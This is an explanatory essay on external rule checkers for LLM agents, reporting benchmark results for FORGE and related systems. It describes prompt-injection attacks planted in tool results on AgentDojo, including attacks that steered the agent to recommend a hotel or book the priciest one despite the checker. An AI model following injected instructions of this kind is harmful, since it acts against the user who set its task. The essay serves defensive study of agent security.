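The 48% and 93% figures measure task success, since the February version reports them as pass rates. It also describes the rise between them as an improvement in compliance. Both rates come from tasks that tempt agents to break rules. For the six-task revision, Palumbo and colleagues chose each task to represent a type of violation. In one, a customer keeps pressing for a cancellation that the policy forbids.

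The October results are a much better guide to what a company could expect because they cover every airline and shop task, with four runs per model. Both groups of agents also had the written policy in their prompts, whereas in the earlier versions the agents with the checker had to rely on its error messages instead.

All the airline gain came from tasks in which FORGE blocked at least one call. On those tasks, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, and on the rest it stayed at 84.8%. In the shop, success rose from 74.0% to 82.3% on tasks with a blocked call and fell slightly on the others. The agents usually recovered from a rejection, completing the task in 52 of the 68 airline runs that included one and 108 of the 131 such shop runs. Reddy and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-5.2.

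FORGE didn't stop agents from breaking the airline policy's rule of one tool call at a time, because the Datalog policy didn't include that rule. Agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of their tool-calling turns without FORGE and in 34.0% with it. τ²-bench doesn't explicitly score the rule either.

### Checking the tools before the session starts

FORGE starts only after an agent proposes an action. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts earlier, by checking whether the tools an agent has requested are safe to combine. It then tracks what data the agent handles while it works.

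Each tool has a security level (public, internal, confidential or restricted) and a policy that specifies, among other things, whether it sends data outside. The first phase combines these policies by always taking the strictest value. If *C*ᵢ is the level of tool *i* and *C*₀ is the level of the initial data, the level of the whole session is:

*C* = max(*C*₀, *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ)

Adding a tool to a session can only make the combined policy stricter, so a session with a public web tool and a confidential database tool is confidential. The system refuses to start this session because confidential data could reach the outside.

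A checker has to check the full set of tools together because some conflicts don't show up in pairs. Suppose the first tool may run in network zones A and B, the second in B and C, and the third in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone is allowed for all three.

Schneider and colleagues tried every combination of the 16 policies that govern their catalogue of 32 tools. In the default mode, which requires every tool to have clearance for the session's level, the system blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. In a looser mode, which lets tools of different levels share data as long as the data stays inside the organisation, it blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These are shares of possible combinations, so they don't show how many attacks the system would stop or how much ordinary work it would prevent. A different catalogue would also give different figures.

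The first phase also ignores the order of calls. Posting a public announcement and then reading the salary list is harmless, but the system gives it the same verdict as reading the salaries and then posting.

The second phase is more precise because it tracks what the agent reads. The session's sensitivity level starts at public, rises to match the most sensitive item read so far, and never falls. In one example, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then looks up salaries. The lookup succeeds, but when the agent later tries to upload a file to an outside service, the system blocks the upload and ends the session.

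Schneider and colleagues demonstrated this phase in only three scenarios, which don't fit the first phase well. In the harmless scenario, an agent queries a database and posts a summary to Slack. Their catalogue classes database access as confidential and Slack as an outbound tool, and the printed rules reject that combination in both modes, so the session apparently would never have started. The experiments don't measure how much of an agent's normal work gets past the first phase, which is the important question for a real deployment.

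### Rules against hostile inputs

The case for rules outside the model is strongest when someone is trying to mislead the agent. The model reads the instructions in its prompt alongside other text, and a clever attacker can write text that overrides them. This doesn't work on a program that checks where an email is going and what influenced it, because the program doesn't interpret the attacker's argument.

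FORGE's October version tests this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as banking and travel planning while text planted in its tool results tries to divert it. The agent ran on GPT-4o from August 2024. Palumbo and colleagues compared FORGE with the policy of an earlier system called FIDES, which blocks important actions once the agent has read untrusted text. The table shows results when a program also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results:

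| Checker | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FORGE stopped nearly as many attacks as the FIDES policy and let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks. For these tests, Palumbo and colleagues gave FORGE rules about individual arguments instead of the whole conversation. After the agent reads an untrusted document, it may still pay a recipient the user named, but FORGE rejects the payment if the recipient's name appears only in the document. These rules are mostly free of the coarseness in the email example.

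The 0.9% includes attempts that FORGE blocked. AgentDojo scored 43 attacks as successful, but FORGE had refused all of the attacker's calls in 33 of them. In the other ten, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, and FORGE doesn't check the final answer.

However, FORGE lowered the agent's task completion rate by 21 percentage points when nobody was attacking it. FORGE refused at least one call in 151 of the 485 runs without an attack, and the agent completed its task in only 36 of those 151. Many of these refusals must have been false blocks. A newer model might recover from them more often, but it might also resist more attacks without a checker.

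The main objection is that rules cover only the cases their writers foresaw. In one AgentDojo attack, the agent was told to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris for the dates of the user's trip. The user had set a price limit and wanted the best-rated hotel within it. FORGE's rules checked that the hotel was in a trusted catalogue, but they didn't compare prices or ratings. Without the repeated reminders, three such bookings went through. Palumbo and colleagues had foreseen a similar case, in which the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, and had written a rule that works out which file that is, but they hadn't written one for hotels.

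More general rules need less foresight. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests five such rules, each of which requires earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending files outside. The rules don't depend on tool names, so they can apply to tools that their author never saw. But their basic form doesn't tie an approval to a particular object or period of time, and adding those details requires knowledge of the task.

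FORGE also refuses any action that no rule allows, so an unforeseen action gets through only if a rule is too broad, as happened with the hotel booking. This is safer than listing every forbidden action, but it also blocks legitimate requests that the rule writer didn't foresee.

The objection is therefore strongest for rules meant to check whether an action is what the user wanted, because users can want almost anything. It is weaker for rules that limit a few serious effects, such as payments to new recipients or confidential data leaving the company. Rule writers need to know which tools can cause these effects, but they don't have to predict what an attacker will write.
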